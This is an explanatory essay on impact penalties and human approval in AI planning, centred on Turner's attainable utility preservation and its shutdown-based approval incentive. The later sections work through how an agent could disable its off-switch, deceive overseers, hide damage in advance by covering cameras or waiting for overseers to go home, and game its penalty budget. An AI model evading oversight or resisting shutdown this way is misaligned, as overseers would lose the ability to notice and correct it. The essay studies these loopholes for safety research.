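# Human approval as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable side effects in AI planning

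## Side effects, impact penalties and the role of approval

An AI system that plans towards a goal changes other things along the way, and nobody can list all the unacceptable changes in advance. One answer is to use human approval to separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine researchers asking a system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computing power to search broadly through possible remedies, and the researchers might well approve it. Another builds more and more robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and efficiently, but does serious harm to the biosphere. The researchers might disapprove of this plan even if it produced a cure quickly.

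Roughly, the team wants the AI to "find a cure without doing anything drastic". Taylor and colleagues warn that naive attempts to turn such a wish into a formal objective usually reward behaviour that nobody intended. Much of the early research tried to measure how drastic a plan is without asking anyone. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from that research, which tends to get stuck when somebody has to say what people care about.

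### Penalising change

A side effect is a change an agent (any system that chooses actions to reach a goal) causes that is not part of its assigned goal. A negative side effect is one that people would not want. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designers can subtract points for that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls or do other harm that nobody thought to penalize. A reward that covers only a small part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain at its task.

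Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, uses "side effect" more narrowly. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, she reserved the term for an impact that the agent does not need for its objective, such as breaking a vase that a robot could have gone around. The wider sense is more useful here because an agent sometimes cannot achieve its objective without causing harm. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If the rug covers the only route, someone has to decide whether delivering the box is worth dirtying the rug.

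An impact measure is a formula that scores how much a plan changes the world, so that the designer can penalise large changes without having foreseen them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent its ordinary goal and subtract a weighted penalty, and most later proposals have the same shape:

overall score = task score − λ × impact

The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose the straight path past the box's starting point and through the vase earns 10 points and a detour earns 9. Moving the box counts as 1 unit of impact on either route, and breaking the vase adds 4 more. At λ = 1, the straight path scores 5 and the detour 8, so the robot takes the detour. At λ = 0.1, the scores are 9.5 and 8.9, so it breaks the vase. At λ = 10, both routes score below zero, so it does best to stand still. Any weight between 0.25 and 9 makes the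 robot take the detour, but real designers do not know where this range lies or how wide it is. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the common practice of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does what the designer wants. The paper points out that lowering the weight in fixed steps can take the agent directly from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

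The formula also needs a baseline, the course of events with which it compares the plan. Researchers usually use what would happen if the agent did nothing or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, if nobody had ever managed to switch the agent on. The world as the agent found it is a more obvious baseline but a poor one, because, as Amodei and colleagues note, the agent would then resist every source of change, including other people's actions. On AXRP, Krakovna gives the example of a sandwich that somebody is about to eat. Eating it removes every other possible use of the sandwich, so an agent rewarded for keeping possibilities open has a reason to take it away.

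Doing nothing also has problems as a baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash. The baseline can also reward the agent for undoing its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure departures from it, partly to find out which one produces such incentives. In one of its test cases, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can lower its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. A later variant restarts the comparison at every step, asking what would follow if the agent stopped now. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it also removes the incentive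 to do useful tidying up, such as closing the front door on the way to the shops.

### Why size alone cannot draw the line

There are decent reasons to start from the size of side effects. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disruption is more likely to make it worse than better. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, also expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects has no such core, and omitting one could be catastrophic.

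Taylor and colleagues want a system asked to build a house for a homeless family to avoid stripping the neighbours' houses for materials, even if nobody tells it not to. A penalty on the size of side effects will discourage this. But it will also penalise the enormous change in the family's life once they have somewhere to live, so the system might score best by building the house and then preventing anyone from moving in.

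Exempting whatever follows from the finished task would only partly solve this problem. Taylor and colleagues suggest something close to it, using the system's model of causes and effects to separate the consequences of the house from the consequences of building it, but they concede that the fit is imperfect. Their examples show why. If a badly designed house collapses years later, that follows from the finished task, but nobody wants it. Nobody minds spending money on timber, though that is a consequence of the building work. The Arbital entry illustrates the same problem with an order to paint all cars pink. Once the cars are pink, their owners notice, and if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, the machines keep replicating. Both are consequences of the cars being pink, and the difference is that people accept the first but not the second.

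Measuring more carefully does not help either. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Of the available reactions, the one with the best ratio of product to waste may release mostly toxic waste, while another releases only harmless substances such as oxygen. The penalty then steers the system to the toxic reaction. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, only makes the system shut down the plant. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a more extreme case, in which an AI system works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that within a billion years the planets will stray far from their expected orbits. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

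A penalty on the size of side effects also discourages improvements. If the chemical plant could capture carbon dioxide at no cost while it did its work, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the penalty gives it a reason not to. Amodei and colleagues write that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool, where the fastest route kicks a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the harm by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water takes a great deal of work. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's late husband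 took, it can't be restored. The robot's action is the same in all three cases, but the harm depends on what people value about the water. Armstrong argues that the robot can't simply avoid every action that might do irreparable harm, because almost any action does such harm according to some conceivable set of preferences, and the robot would never move.

Several readers tried to derive the right answers from the physical facts. Michael Cohen suggested that losing an expensive salt mixture would count as an impact on its own, since it sets back many different goals by the cost of making the mixture again. Donald Hobson proposed looking further ahead. If the water is on its way to a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong, the later difference is vast even though the buckets look alike. Both ideas handle the industrial water fairly well but help little with the bathwater,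 which is cheap to replace and sets off no chain of events. Armstrong raised the bathwater case in his reply to Hobson.

Alex Turner, whose own impact measure was under discussion, thought the framing was wrong. In his view, a measure has to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want from it, and need not work out how each bucket matters to people. An agent that needlessly walks around a bucket has done nothing dangerous. Armstrong granted that the detour is harmless in this particular pool, but replied that sometimes the robot has to kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when. Krakovna restated Armstrong's objection in the same thread: a measure with no information about preferences cannot distinguish a treasured bucket from an ordinary one. She has since said on AXRP that a useful measure without such information is probably impossible, though she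 is not sure how much she likes the bucket example.

A distinction is value-laden when nobody can draw it reliably without knowing what people want. Arbital's *Value-laden* stresses that this requires a great deal of complicated information about human goals, and knowledge of how to apply it. A scale can measure the mass of the waste from a chemical plant, but whether the waste is acceptable is value-laden, as is whether the robot has put the bucket "back as it was". Context alone can also change whether a side effect is acceptable. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), knocking over a vase is acceptable if the robot is trying to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not.

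Impact measures can still be useful, and the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Armstrong thinks a measure needs some human preferences but by no means all of them, because people with very different values can still agree that an effect is small. Krakovna accepts a measure that contains preferences if it needs less information about them than a full account of human values would. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes this mixed approach. It keeps the comparison with doing nothing at each step but penalizes only changes for the worse, so the system still needs to be told what counts as worse.

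### Approval as an incentive and as evidence

People can supply that information by approving or disapproving. The overseer is the person or group whose approval counts (the research team in the Parkinson's example). The approval signal is whatever conveys the overseer's judgement to the agent, such as a rating, a yes or no, a correction, or a decision to shut the agent down.

How the agent uses a signal of disapproval matters as much as the signal itself. Suppose the owner of the robot in the vase example shouts whenever something breaks. If each shout subtracts five points from the robot's score, disapproval works as an incentive. The robot goes round the vase to avoid the penalty, without needing to estimate what the vase is worth to anyone, and it loses nothing by breaking the vase while the owner is out. If the robot instead uses the shout to revise its estimate of what the owner wants,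 disapproval works as evidence. The robot then has grounds to spare the vase even when the owner is out, and perhaps to spare the lamp beside it.

Treating approval as evidence of what people want leaves more room for misinterpretation than treating it as a direct measure of success, although it sounds like the better option. If the owner shouts when the robot breaks a vase, the robot might infer that the owner dislikes noise and break the next one quietly. Taylor and colleagues discuss a design by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in which an agent treats its reward as evidence about the true goal. The designers must still give that agent a way of representing the world and sensible starting assumptions about which goals people might have. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies a less obvious problem with agents that learn their values from people: an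 agent's current values can conflict with the ones it is about to learn, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning process.

Many designs use approval both as information and as an incentive. A system can learn from past verdicts which plans its overseer rejects, and then lose points for any plan that resembles them. This penalty is an approval incentive, which means that the agent's objective gives it a reason to avoid plans the overseer would disapprove of.

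Approval can enter the planning at several points. If the research team can switch the system off, a plan that would provoke them to do so is poor for almost any goal, because a system that is off achieves nothing. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) relies on this in its treatment of attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve. The system can also predict which changes people would object to if asked, and choose plans that avoid them. Designers can train a penalty on examples of actions that an overseer has approved or rejected, so that it covers similar actions. An approval-directed agent always takes the action it expects the overseer to rate most highly.

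Finally, the system can ask permission before it does anything consequential. The Arbital entry on low impact suggests that a measure that does not distinguish good effects from bad could still rank a plan's effects by size, so that the operators know which ones to ask about.

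## How the prospect of being shut down discourages disapproved plans

Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) has no term for approval, so it penalizes a change whether or not anyone minds it. Approval still matters because overseers can switch the agent off. An action that makes them more likely to do so changes how well the agent could achieve every goal, and the penalty for that can be large. Turner calls the result an approval incentive. Its strength depends on the details of the formula, which he first published in 2018.

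### Measuring what an agent could achieve

Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present position if it tried. Turner compares utility to the money a person has, and attainable utility to the extra money they could make within a year by acting as well as possible.

Formally, a goal is a utility function u, which gives any run of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the action under consideration. The attainable utility is then

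Qᵤ(h, a) = Σₒ maxₐ Σₒ … maxₐ Σₒ u(future) × p(future)

Here "future" is one possible sequence of actions and observations, from the action a until m steps later. The agent's model of the world gives p(future), the probability of those observations given those actions. Each Σₒ sums over the agent's possible next observations, and each maxₐ picks the best action in response. This alternation is called an expectimax.

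Suppose a robot's goal is to get a cup of coffee, and it is considering walking to the kitchen. Its model gives a 70% chance that the pot is full, in which case it can score 1. Otherwise its best option is a café that has a 50% chance of being open, which is worth 0.5. The attainable utility of walking to the kitchen is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Turner starts from the idea that an impact is a change in people's ability to achieve their goals. Since that ability is hard to formalise, he uses the agent's own ability as a stand-in. He also counts every goal that a computer program could score, so that nobody has to pick out the important ones. The penalty for an action is

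Penalty(h, a) = Σᵤ w(u) × | expected Qᵤ after doing nothing − expected Qᵤ after a |

The weight w(u) is 2 to the power of −ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is the length of the program that computes u, so simple goals count for more. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference, so the agent is penalized for gains as well as losses. Using up the planet's resources on paperclips makes most other goals harder to achieve, while inventing a powerful general-purpose algorithm makes most of them easier. Turner wants to discourage both, because an agent that gains power over the future is dangerous even if it has not yet damaged anything.

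The penalty for an action compares two plans that are identical up to that action. In one, the agent then does nothing until the original plan would have ended, and in the other, it takes the action and does nothing after that. If the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the penalty for crossing compares "open, wait, wait" with "open, cross, wait". The formula measures attainable utility at the end of the wait, so it includes delayed effects. Turner also calculates the penalty immediately after the action, to catch effects that fade during the wait, and uses the larger of the two values.

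Turner proves that an agent can't get anything done without incurring some penalty. If an action makes the agent's own goal more attainable, it must raise the probability of some observation that scores well for that goal. Other utility functions also give that observation a high score, so the action changes how attainable they are too. The same argument works in reverse for an action that makes the goal less attainable.

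### The unit of impact and the budget

The raw penalty is a number between 0 and 1 with no obvious scale. To give it one, Turner imagines a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The immediate penalty for switching on this device is the ImpactUnit, and the designers choose a budget N, the number of such units the agent may spend. The agent then ranks its plans by

u′ = u − (sum of the penalties for each action in the plan) ÷ (N × ImpactUnit)

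The product N × ImpactUnit is the agent's allowance. Turner proves that the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds it. The agent's original goal can give a plan at most 1 point, and a penalty larger than the allowance subtracts more than 1, so the plan's total falls below zero. Later actions can't undo this, because penalties are never negative. Doing nothing incurs no penalty and scores at least zero, so the agent prefers it.

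The 2018 post gives a small example in which an agent can knock over a bucket of paint, which paints the next square, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The penalty covers four goals, each with a weight of a quarter: the square painted, the square not painted, the agent in the closet, and the agent out of it. The agent's own goal is a painted square, and the allowance is 0.5. Knocking over the bucket makes one goal (the square not painted) unreachable, so the penalty is 0.25. Dividing this by the allowance gives 0.5, so the plan scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet makes two goals unreachable, the painted square and being outside. The penalty divided by the allowance is then 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the agent doesn't achieve its own goal, so the plan scores 0 − 1 = −1. The agent knocks over the bucket and then does nothing.

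Even when an action's penalty is below the allowance, the action is better than doing nothing only if its gain exceeds the penalty. For example, if the penalty uses up 80% of the allowance, the action must add more than 0.8 to the agent's score on its own goal.

Turner adds several rules to stop the agent from getting around the budget. The agent recalculates the ImpactUnit at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value found so far. Any action it expects to raise the unit receives a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. If the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing receives the same penalty. Past penalties also count against the budget until the end of an epoch, a period much longer than the agent's plans are meant to cover; Turner suggests a hundred years. Without this rule, an agent that pressed a button for an uncertain reward could keep pressing after each failure,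 because each new plan would start with a full budget. At each step, the agent works out the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes its first action.

### Why the threat of shutdown costs so much

Turner stipulates that a deactivated agent receives only blank observations, and that every utility function scores these as zero. The deactivated agent's attainable utility is therefore zero for every goal, including goals unrelated to its task.

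This makes it possible to separate the effect of shutdown from the rest of the penalty. Suppose that an agent has an attainable utility of 0.8 for every goal while it is running and 0 when it is off, and that the weights add up to 1. Suppose too that the damage it is considering has no direct effect on what it could achieve. Its expected attainable utility is then 0.8 × (1 − chance of shutdown), and the penalty reduces to

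penalty = 0.8 × change in the chance of shutdown

Suppose the allowance is 0.1. If the agent does nothing, there is a 2% chance that its overseers will shut it down before the plan ends. If it does the damage, they will probably be angry, and the chance rises to 32%. Expected attainable utility falls from 0.784 to 0.544. The penalty of 0.24 is more than twice the allowance, so the agent won't do the damage, however much it would help with the task. Any rise in the chance of shutdown of more than 12.5 percentage points would exceed the allowance, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.

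Nobody has to tell the agent that the damage is bad, but its model of the world has to predict what the overseers would shut it down for. Turner therefore expects AUP to encourage "a limited degree of value awareness", although whether it can do so without information about human values is disputed. If the overseers would shut down a robot for spilling the late husband's bathwater but not for spilling ordinary water, the two spills carry different penalties, even if the physical facts about the water don't distinguish them.

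The same formula discourages the agent from making shutdown less likely. Suppose the overseers are undecided about an agent and have a 50% chance of switching it off. A plan that lowers the chance to 30% raises expected attainable utility from 0.4 to 0.56. The penalty is 0.16, and the agent rejects the plan. It does so whether the plan would have reassured the overseers with excellent work or deceived them. The agent has a reason to leave the chance of shutdown where it would be if it did nothing, which is not the same as a reason to please anyone.

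An agent without the penalty also has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it can protect its task either by behaving or by disabling the switch. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to the common suggestion that people could just turn off an AI that does something bad. He argues that the vast majority of objectives give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than any human would have prepared for the attempt. AUP is meant to penalize such preparations enough to deter them.

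In Turner's example, an agent stands in one of three squares, and the penalty covers three goals, one for being in each square. The agent believes there is a 95% chance that a human will try to shut it down. If it does nothing, it will probably be unable to reach any of the squares, whereas disabling the switch keeps all three within reach. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95, which becomes 1.9 when divided by an allowance of 0.5. This is above the limit of 1, so the agent does not disable the switch. If the agent shuts itself down, it changes the outcome only in the 5% of cases where the human would have left it running, and the scaled penalty is 0.1.

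The comparison with doing nothing also changes as events unfold. Suppose the agent at first gives shutdown a chance of only 0.1%, and then sees the human take out the off-switch. Doing nothing now leads almost certainly to shutdown, so disabling the switch again incurs a penalty of about 1.9. The same reasoning covers an agent that people are about to confine in a box. Confinement will greatly reduce its abilities, but this will happen if the agent does nothing, so it incurs no penalty for allowing it and does incur one for escaping.

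All this assumes that the agent chooses plans by the formula. Turner has since added a warning to the top of the 2018 post because the post treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He now thinks that reward mostly works by shaping the computations a system learns, and that a system trained on a reward won't necessarily pursue it. The proofs still hold for a planner that maximises u′, but they don't show that training on an AUP reward produces such a planner.

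### What the overseers have to commit to

The threat of shutdown discourages damage only if the damage changes the chance of shutdown. Suppose the overseers of the agent in the worked example often switch machines off for unrelated reasons, so that it has a 95% chance of shutdown even if it does no damage. Damage can then raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so the penalty is at most 0.04, which is within the allowance of 0.1. If shutdown is certain, damage can't make it more likely, and the agent stays idle only because of the rule for an ImpactUnit of zero.

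For this reason, Turner asks the overseers to promise in advance not to shut the agent down before the epoch ends, unless it reports that its ImpactUnit has dropped to zero or they see it behave badly. If they keep this promise, and the agent's model predicts that they will, a well-behaved agent has almost no chance of being shut down during the epoch. Bad behaviour that the overseers are sure to see and punish then raises that chance from nearly zero to nearly one and incurs almost the full 0.8.

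The promise restricts the overseers as well as the agent. They can't switch the agent off to save electricity or because they have found a better model, since every such shutdown it can foresee weakens the link between being shut down and its own conduct. They also have to agree on what counts as bad behaviour, at least well enough for the agent to predict their reaction.

The penalty captures less of an action's long-term effect as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent might sit idle for decades and then act when the penalty is smallest. To discourage this, Turner suggests a second commitment, in which the overseers would promise to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again. He lists this idea among his open questions and asks how far anyone can trust the reasoning behind it.

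The overseers must also still be able to shut the agent down. Turner later defended the idea by arguing that people can stop an AUP agent if they dislike what it is beginning to do, because it has not gained power over them. The approval incentive therefore depends on the rest of the penalty. If the agent finds a way to gain power with little penalty, the prospect of shutdown does much less to discourage plans the overseers would disapprove of.

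### Damage that nobody is likely to notice

The threat of shutdown deters damage less when overseers are unlikely to notice it, because they can't react to what they don't know about. In the earlier example, damage raised the chance of shutdown from 2% to 32%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will notice that damage, the expected rise falls from 30 percentage points to 3, and the penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.024. That is less than a quarter of the allowance, so the threat of shutdown no longer rules the damage out. The agent will go ahead if the damage adds more than 0.24 to its task score and the rest of the AUP penalty does not stop it.

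Turner admits that the agent may have small, bad impacts, but writes that it will do so only "if it's practically sure we won't find out." How sure it must be depends on the allowance and on how the overseers react. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 and discovering the damage would make the overseers 30 percentage points more likely to shut the agent down. The damage then passes the test whenever the chance of discovery is below about 42%, so the agent can be far from sure that it will go unnoticed. If the overseers always shut the agent down on discovering damage, the threshold falls to about 13%. Cutting the allowance to 0.001 as well lowers it to roughly one chance in 800. A strict reaction and a tiny allowance together come close to what Turner describes, but an allowance that small also rules out a lot of useful work.

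The formula penalizes covering up damage after the fact more heavily. It penalizes each action separately, so an agent that does the damage in plain view immediately incurs a penalty of 0.24. If the agent then hides the evidence and cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the chance of shutdown falls from 32% to 5%. That change adds a penalty of 0.216, which nearly doubles the total.

The agent incurs a much smaller penalty if it hides the damage in advance. Before anything has gone wrong, covering a camera may not affect the chance of shutdown, in which case it adds no penalty through this channel. The damage that follows adds a penalty of only 0.024. Instead of covering the camera, the agent could wait for the overseers to go home, or choose damage that comes to light only after the point at which the formula measures attainable utility. Overseers can close some of these gaps by treating a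 covered camera as bad behaviour in itself, but only if they notice it. Interference with the approval signal itself is a larger problem of the same kind.

Turner lists concealment among the strategies that could defeat the penalty, and proposes a check called intent verification. It gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the agent's original goal more attainable than doing nothing would, which rules the action out. Covering a camera would normally fail the check, because it doesn't help to paint a car. But if the quickest way of painting the car involves damage that would get the agent shut down halfway through, covering the camera could let the agent finish, so the action would pass. Turner hoped that the check would lead to a proof that such strategies fail, but the 2018 post does not contain one.

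### What the gridworld tests measured

Turner first tested AUP in gridworlds, which are small simulations where an agent moves one square at a time. In five of the seven levels, the agent had to avoid a particular side effect: wedging a block in a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog, stopping a person from eating sushi, or putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. In another, it had to break an obstacle only if a building was on fire. The seventh, called Survival Incentive, had an off-switch. The penalty used one goal for each possible state of the board instead of all computable utility functions.

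Turner thought that only the off-switch level really showed what AUP could do, since he expected relative reachability, the rival measure from Krakovna and colleagues, to pass the other six. In that level, the simulation shuts the agent down after two turns, before it can reach its goal, unless it disables the switch. The agent should leave the switch alone and fail to reach the goal. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error got this wrong because it could look only one step past its action. Turner accepted the criticism that using such simple levels is like testing a general intelligence on tic-tac-toe, but thought the results supported his basic reasoning.

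The first formal paper made AUP much easier to compute. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the set of all computable goals with a finite list of auxiliary reward functions. In place of the m-step expectimax they used Q-values, a standard measure in reinforcement learning that adds up the rewards an agent can expect from an action onwards and gives later rewards less weight. The budget and the paperclip device disappeared. The new formula, for an action a in a state s, is

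R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

R is the task reward. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in each auxiliary Q-value compared with doing nothing, and Scale is the total of those Q-values if the agent does nothing. The weight λ has the same role as in other impact measures.

The change matters for the approval incentive because the new formula has no allowance. In the worked example, the damage lowers attainable utility by 0.24 from 0.784, a ratio of about 0.31. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, this subtracts about 0.21 from the reward. If doing the damage earns a task reward of 1, the agent keeps most of that reward, so it does the damage. Even an action that made shutdown certain would have a ratio of 1 and a penalty of 0.67. Turner and colleagues describe the same maximum penalty for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and makes every auxiliary reward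 unattainable. The agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, and never finishes the task if λ is above 1. So a λ high enough for the threat of shutdown to outweigh the full task reward can also stop the agent from doing the task.

The experiments used five levels. In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, and in Damage it should not bump into a person. Correction is the off-switch level in a new form. Offset tests whether the agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt, and Interference whether it stops a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to the states of the board, thirty sets of them by default, and contained no information about crates, people or switches. Five sets turned out to be enough for good results. The researchers also removed or changed one part of the design at a time:

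| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
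| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No impact penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures in Correction suggest that the approval incentive needs a penalty that counts gains as well as losses and measures them against continued inaction. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent could achieve, so a version that penalises only losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. The version that looks one step ahead fails because it underestimates this gain. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and a reward loses 0.4% of its value with each step of delay, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can by disabling the switch on the next move. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference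 between staying on and shutting down is close to 250. The planning version avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent keeps doing nothing, up to the ninth step.

Overseers usually need more than one step to notice damage and react. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore miss most of the threat of being shut down, for the same reason that it misjudges the switch.

Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct, and the planning version's result in Correction supports this for a very simple case. But the simulation shuts the agent down on a timer, regardless of how it has behaved, and no overseer watches it. The test shows that an agent accepts a shutdown that is already on its way, as Turner's theory predicts, but not that an agent avoids causing damage because it might be shut down for it. In Damage, where an agent could hurt someone,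 nobody reacts by switching it off, so only the ordinary penalty discourages the harm.

AUP later did well in much larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects were measured by how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. This version of AUP dropped the Scale term and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary rewards, although one auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough. In a level where cells appear at random, the AUP agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary agent, with 39% of the side effects. In an easier level without those cells, it again earned more reward, with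 only 28% of the side effects. AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects when the agent had to remove red cells. In a level with more green cells to disturb, it cut side effects to 63% of the ordinary agent's but earned less reward.

These are the strongest results for AUP as an impact measure, but they have no bearing on approval because the paper neither assumes nor models another agent, so nobody in SafeLife can disapprove. The penalty is also calculated only one step ahead.

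No known test, from 2018 or since, measures the approval incentive itself. Such a test would need an overseer who sees some of the damage and shuts the agent down on seeing it. The damage would also need to have little direct effect on the auxiliary goals, so that any restraint must come from the threat of shutdown. Researchers could then vary the chance of discovery and see whether the agent starts doing damage at the point the formula predicts.

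*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the most closely related recent experiment, trains agents to choose at random between the best short course of action and the best long one. In unfamiliar environments, these agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown happened. This is useful if the worry is that agents will resist shutdown. But Turner's approval incentive requires an agent to have a reason to avoid behaviour that would make its overseers switch it off, and an agent that is neutral about when that happens has no such reason.

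Some later designs adapt AUP's penalty but account for overseers separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. One uses an extended version of AUP to keep impact low, and others cover deference to people and keeping the off-switch available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty therefore depends directly on the overseers' judgements rather than on a prediction of who will switch the agent off.

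## Objections to shutdown-based approval, and the replies

No experiment has tested the approval incentive, so the case for it rests on argument. Much of that argument is in the comments under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where Turner answered his critics at length. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the broadest objection, which applies to every impact measure, not only AUP.

### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

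Shah doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Turner had judged his formula against a list of properties that a good impact measure should have, and Shah noticed that a useless measure has nearly all of them. This measure gives inaction a penalty of zero and every other action a penalty of 1.01. The agent can earn at most 1 point from its goal, so it never acts. The measure lacks only one listed property, being a "natural kind" (roughly, a real concept rather than an arbitrary rule), and Shah thought that test was too subjective to rely on.

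Shah also argued more broadly that a measure can hardly be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the agent do things people want. He illustrated the conflict with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that ignores values has to treat the two cases alike, so it either permits the catastrophe in the imagined world or blocks harmless work in the real one.

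Turner replied that human goals don't have this form. An agent can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for example by shutting it off. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and he thought the measure had worked if people could recover from what an agent did. Another commenter suggested the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, which a single failure would ruin. Turner doubted that people hold this goal absolutely, since they seem to want as little suffering as possible. He conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations.

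Turner also challenged his critics to describe a threat to humanity's survival that scores as low impact, saying he had yet to see one. One commenter described a gradual disaster in which people depend on AI systems to manage a world that changes faster and faster, until they can no longer choose its direction. The commenter asked in what sense this outcome has more objective impact than the systems' intended behaviour. Turner thought that limiting each agent's impact would at least slow the process. That requires the agents' combined impact to stay within the sum of their budgets. He said a good formula would have this property, but did not claim to have proved it.

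Turner's main answer to Shah's three-way conflict was approval. He wrote that AUP is value-agnostic by design but has "moderate value awareness via approval", and he expected the approval incentives to be fairly strong. Shah welcomed this because approval might capture a good part of what people want, but he argued that AUP becomes less objective the more it depends on approval. He quoted Turner's earlier warning that value learning might fail, so an impact measure shouldn't be based on it. Shah said he would call AUP a value-learning method rather than an impact measure if approval and Turner's other safeguards had strong effects. Turner answered that AUP requires no value-learning input.

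As Turner says, the formula needs no list of values and no examples of good behaviour, but the agent can mispredict its overseers' reactions just as it can mislearn their values. If it wrongly predicts that nobody will mind losing the late husband's bathwater, the threat of shutdown won't protect the bucket. Shah's point therefore holds for whatever share of the safety comes from approval. The rest of the penalty doesn't depend on these predictions, so an AUP agent that misjudges its overseers still has a reason not to gain power. This makes AUP less fragile than a system that relies on learned values alone, though the approval part is still not objective.

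Shah conceded that he had not proved his claim, or even argued for it strongly enough that everyone should believe it. He asked only that anyone making a new proposal explain how it avoids the problem. Turner conceded that AUP was too strict in some ways, and said he had probably spent no more than five minutes thinking seriously about how to relax it. He argued that two months of one person's work was not enough to conclude that no measure could succeed.

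Shah repeated the claim in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started in 2019. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties, and thought that research on impact measures had not yet dealt with it. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful measure probably can't be value-agnostic, and credited the point to Shah.

### Small changes in the chance of shutdown

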